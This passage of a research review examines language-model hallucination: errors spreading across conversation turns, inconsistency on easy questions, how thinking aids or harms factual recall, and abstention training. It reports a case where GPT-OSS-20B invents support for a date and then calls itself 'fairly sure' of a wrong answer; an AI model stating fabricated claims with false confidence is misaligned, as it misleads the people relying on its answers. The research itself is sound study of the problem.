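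The request for 25 items forced the models to go beyond the right answers, but removing the number didn't solve the problem. Larger Pythia models made up more items where smaller ones had repeated themselves, with repetitions falling from 16.4 to 9.7 per list and false items rising from 2.9 to 6.2. Telling models to list only facts they were sure of, and then stop, increased false items in nearly all the models trained to follow instructions. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at stopping.

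### Errors over several turns

In a conversation, a model's earlier replies become part of the text it continues, so a mistake in one reply can also affect later ones. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to measure this. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so each conversation has three turns.

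The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. In the three subjects other than programming, a claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist, the citation details were wrong, or the source failed to support any part of the claim. This is stricter than checking whether the claim is true, because a true claim with the wrong reference still counts as a hallucination. For programming, one invented package, function or installation command made the whole reply a hallucination.

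These are the rates for two of the best models without web search, averaged over the three turns:

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |

Most of the failures were in the content that the models attributed to a source. On the research questions, 28 percent of GPT-5.2's claims had a faulty reference, while 74 percent had content that the source did not support. Fan and colleagues suspect that titles appeared many times in the training data, but a paper's details appeared only in its full text. If so, these high rates are mostly due to facts that were rare in training, and the change between turns is better evidence of how errors spread.

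Hallucination rates rose over the three turns for law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and point to wrong references that reappeared in later replies. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of the 166 wrong references from its first replies (20 percent), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4 percent).

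Repeated references show that some errors carry over, but they are too few to explain most errors in later turns. A false claim could also lead to new false claims, which this count would miss. Or the follow-up questions may have been harder, since people, and models imitating them, tend to ask for more detail as a conversation goes on. A better test would correct the first reply in half the conversations, ask the same follow-up question in all of them and compare the results.

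In programming, the rate fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues explain that those conversations began with broad requests to build something, then narrowed to fixing a function or handling a special case, which left less room to invent code. So the content of the later questions can affect the rate more than any tendency for mistakes to spread.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

A model that can answer an easy question may not answer it correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in November, tested this with 544 prompts that most people find simple. For one prompt, models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four closely related versions, and models had to answer them repeatedly.

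The five best of the 18 models were right in 96 to 98 percent of single attempts, and they could solve every family when given four tries. But when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all versions, their average fell to 85.8 percent. The best model scored 92.4 percent. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

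The models are probably more reliable on ordinary easy questions than these figures suggest, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. The tasks also call for common sense or perception rather than recall of facts, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the figures can't measure how often a model gets a well-known fact right on one attempt and wrong on another.

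The consistency score also combines failures caused by sampling a different token with failures caused by a new version of the prompt changing the probabilities. Greedy decoding would remove most of the variation between attempts at the same prompt, but a model could still get one version of the prompt right and another wrong.

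## How thinking before answering recovers facts and adds errors

Reasoning before answering helped GPT-4 with the questions about senators because they take several steps. It also helps with questions that take only one step, such as naming the band that made its debut at the Boardwalk, though it's less obvious why. On WikiProfile, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

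Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in *Thinking to Recall*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with thinking on or off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. The questions were the 1,000 in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Each model answered every question up to 100 times in each mode.

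They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that is right in 5 of 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 5 percent and a pass@10 of about 42 percent.

For up to 100 attempts, all three models had a higher pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) with thinking than without it on both sets of questions. The gap often grew with more attempts, and thinking nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. This suggests that thinking does more than make fairly likely answers more likely. If that were all it did, the models without thinking should have caught up when given enough attempts.

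However, pass@k also rewards varied guessing. A model that guesses evenly among twenty plausible years will probably give the right one within 100 attempts. This is less of a problem with EntityQuestions, because the researchers used only four kinds of question, all with many possible answers. Accuracy on a single attempt, which is what matters to someone who asks once, also rose.

The gains don't seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90 percent of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one step, and thinking didn't help detectably more with the multi-step questions, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

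### Extra computation

Any text before the answer lets a model do more computation. To test whether the extra computation alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. Compared with thinking off, accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions.

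With its own thinking, the model scored 27.9 and 56.9 percent on slightly smaller versions of the two sets. Meaningless filler therefore provided most of the gain on a single attempt, but it never fully matched real thinking across the whole range of k.

The filler might help partly because it switches thinking on, if the model had more training in that mode. To check, the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." as the filler. The longer filler did better, so length mattered. In one example, the model without thinking said Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. It gave the right year, 2018, after its own thinking and after the long filler, but not after the short one.

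On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved as filler increased to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily up to 16,384. The decline may occur because thousands of tokens of repeated text are so unlike what normally comes before an answer.

### Related facts

Gekhman and colleagues found that the models' thinking on these questions consisted mostly of possible answers, plans for searches the models couldn't run, and related facts, and rarely contained logical steps. The researchers suspected that writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming.

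They tested this by extracting the facts from each piece of thinking. They removed anything that the question already stated or that gave away the right answer or the model's own answer. Then they turned thinking off and gave the model the remaining list along with the question. This short list restored most of the gain in pass@k and worked much better than filler of the same length.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed all ten kings. It correctly named Birendra with thinking off when given that list without the statement about the tenth king. When given filler text instead, it named the seventh king.

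The lists could still mention the right answer in another context, which might have served as a hint. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the lists helped less, but still clearly more than filler.

Listing Manchester bands and their early concerts could help with the Boardwalk question in the same way. If a model can recall the Boardwalk when given Oasis, but not the reverse, writing "Oasis" as a candidate would let it use the connection it has.

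*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write such connecting facts explicitly. More than half of these facts brought out knowledge that the models could not produce when asked directly, according to another model's assessment. But the questions came with some retrieved information, so this was not a closed-book test.

### False facts in the thinking

A model can also prime itself with false facts. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact in the thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 percent of the final answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were true, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

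Much of that difference could come from hard questions, which tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question. For each question, they plotted accuracy after thinking with a false fact against accuracy after thinking without one. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If false facts made no difference, the expected slope would be 1. But some of these accuracies are based on as few as ten attempts, and the random variation in such small samples can by itself pull a fitted slope below 1.

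A simulation in the same paper gives better evidence. It calculates how accurate the model would be if it used only certain attempts at each question:

| Attempts used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those whose thinking contained facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those whose thinking contained only true facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Every row covers the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gains. The gains are modest, about 3 percentage points in total. The selection also depends on web search, which a model could use to look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest instead rewarding models for true intermediate facts during training.

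The results don't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because a model may settle on a wrong answer early and then generate false details that support it.

### Training models to recall

Models learn to think mainly by solving math and programming problems, which may not teach them to search their own memory well. Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* by adding "think step-by-step" to questions for four models that already think by default. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. On math problems, three of the models did slightly worse, though GPT-5.2 did better.

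They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. The reward was one point for an answer that exactly matched the reference and half a point for one that only contained it. On new TriviaQA questions, the share of answers that contained the correct one rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it rose from 30.7 to 34.9 percent. The improvement on SimpleQA, from 3.5 to 4.1 percent, was too small to rule out chance.

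After training, the model's thinking was only slightly longer and did not look consistently better. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model incorrectly reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling". Ma and Hewitt acknowledge that the trained model often just reaches the right answer sooner.

Reinforcement learning can improve recall even when a model answers without thinking first. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer directly, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30 to 46 percent. After training, models did about as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before.

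The advantage shrank with more attempts, and by 256 attempts the untrained models could usually find the same answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training mostly turned unlikely right answers into the most likely ones. As in Ma and Hewitt's experiment, there was little or no gain on SimpleQA. The models rarely answered those questions correctly, so the training had few right answers to reward.

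Both rewards scored a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", apart from a small penalty for bad formatting in Ma and Hewitt's. This favors guessing, as do tests that count only right answers. Neither study reports whether the trained models declined fewer questions.

### Why o3 hallucinated more than o1

In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card, a report on safety tests, for its models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 33 percent of the questions in PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. That was about twice the rate of the older o1. The last two columns below are calculated from OpenAI's figures, assuming that both published rates are shares of all questions.

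| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

According to OpenAI, o3 makes more right claims and more wrong claims than o1 because it makes more claims overall. The table supports this. Per 1,000 questions, o3 gave 120 more right answers than o1 and 170 more wrong ones. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less.

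Many headlines presented the result as a sign that newer models hallucinate more. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that the result deserved so much attention, and noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA (Willison, 2025). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because all three models think before answering and they differ in size and training.

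### More right answers and more wrong ones

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, provide a more direct comparison. They gave six models 800 SimpleQA questions with thinking off and then with a small amount of thinking. (For the two GPT-5 models, "off" means the minimal setting, which produced no thinking in this test.)

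| Model | Right, off | Right, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% |

The number of questions a model gets wrong depends on how many it attempts and how often those attempts are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 41.7 percent of the questions without thinking and 70.5 percent with it, while the share of its attempts that were wrong barely changed, from 70 to 68 percent. It therefore gave more right answers and more wrong ones. GPT-5 also attempted more questions with thinking, but the share of its attempts that were wrong fell from 55 to 26 percent, so it gave fewer wrong answers. The two Qwen models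 gave fewer wrong answers only because they declined more often.

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models with increasing amounts of thinking and found that thinking beyond a modest amount seldom improved accuracy. Several OpenAI models gave more wrong answers as they thought longer. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. Of GPT-OSS-20B's new wrong answers, 95 percent were to questions it had declined to answer when it thought less. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers as it thought longer, but for 93 percent of the questions it stopped getting wrong, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

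In one example, GPT-OSS-20B declined to answer after brief thinking. With longer thinking, it wrote that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005" and made up support for that date. It then wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the year and gave it as its answer, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It resembles the way errors snowball within an answer, except that it happens before the answer begins.

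They also prove a limit on what thinking can achieve. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model's weights hold I bits of information about the right one, then however long it thinks,

chance of not answering correctly ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m

A birthday has m = 365 possible values, so log₂ m is about 8.5. A model with no information about the date must fail at least 88 percent of the time, and a model with 4 bits of information must fail at least 41 percent of the time. Thinking can't increase I, the information the model has about the date, but it can help the model use information it would otherwise miss. This is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' results and may explain why a little thinking helps but much more brings little further improvement.

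A later study, *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), asked models about invented terms and names. More thinking reduced false answers in GPT-OSS-20B, one of the same models. When asked where an invented term came from, it made something up 73 percent of the time with low thinking effort and 44 percent with medium effort. Zhao and colleagues' result might conflict with this because they told the model to answer only when it was sure. At low effort, it probably declined many questions that it attempted with more thinking.

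### Effects of training models to think

Training a model to think can also change its answers, apart from the effect of the thinking. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models trained to think with similar models that weren't. Those trained on example reasoning and then with reinforcement learning became more accurate. DeepSeek-R1, for example, answered 28.5 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

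Models trained with only one of the two stages mostly became less accurate. The accuracy of one trained with only reinforcement learning fell from 45.4 to 15.5 percent on TriviaQA. Such models often repeated the same flawed line of thought or gave an answer that didn't match their thinking. But Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, so a refusal counted the same as a false answer.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's long answers had a smaller share of correct claims than DeepSeek-V3's, even though R1's were less detailed. A model can therefore improve on short questions while its longer answers become less reliable.

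Training models to think may also make them less likely to abstain when they should. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested models on questions that have no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't stated. Two models trained to think abstained 24 percent less often on average than the models they were built from. They sometimes expressed doubt in their thinking but still gave a definite answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reported that newer models trained to think still tended to abstain less reliably than versions trained only to follow instructions.

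This habit seems easy to change. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models to imitate copies of themselves instructed to abstain. Ten updates on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem made the models almost ten times less likely to answer anyway after noticing that information was missing.

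In those problems, a model can detect from the question alone that information is missing. The Boardwalk question is complete, so a model has to determine whether the name it produced was recalled or guessed.
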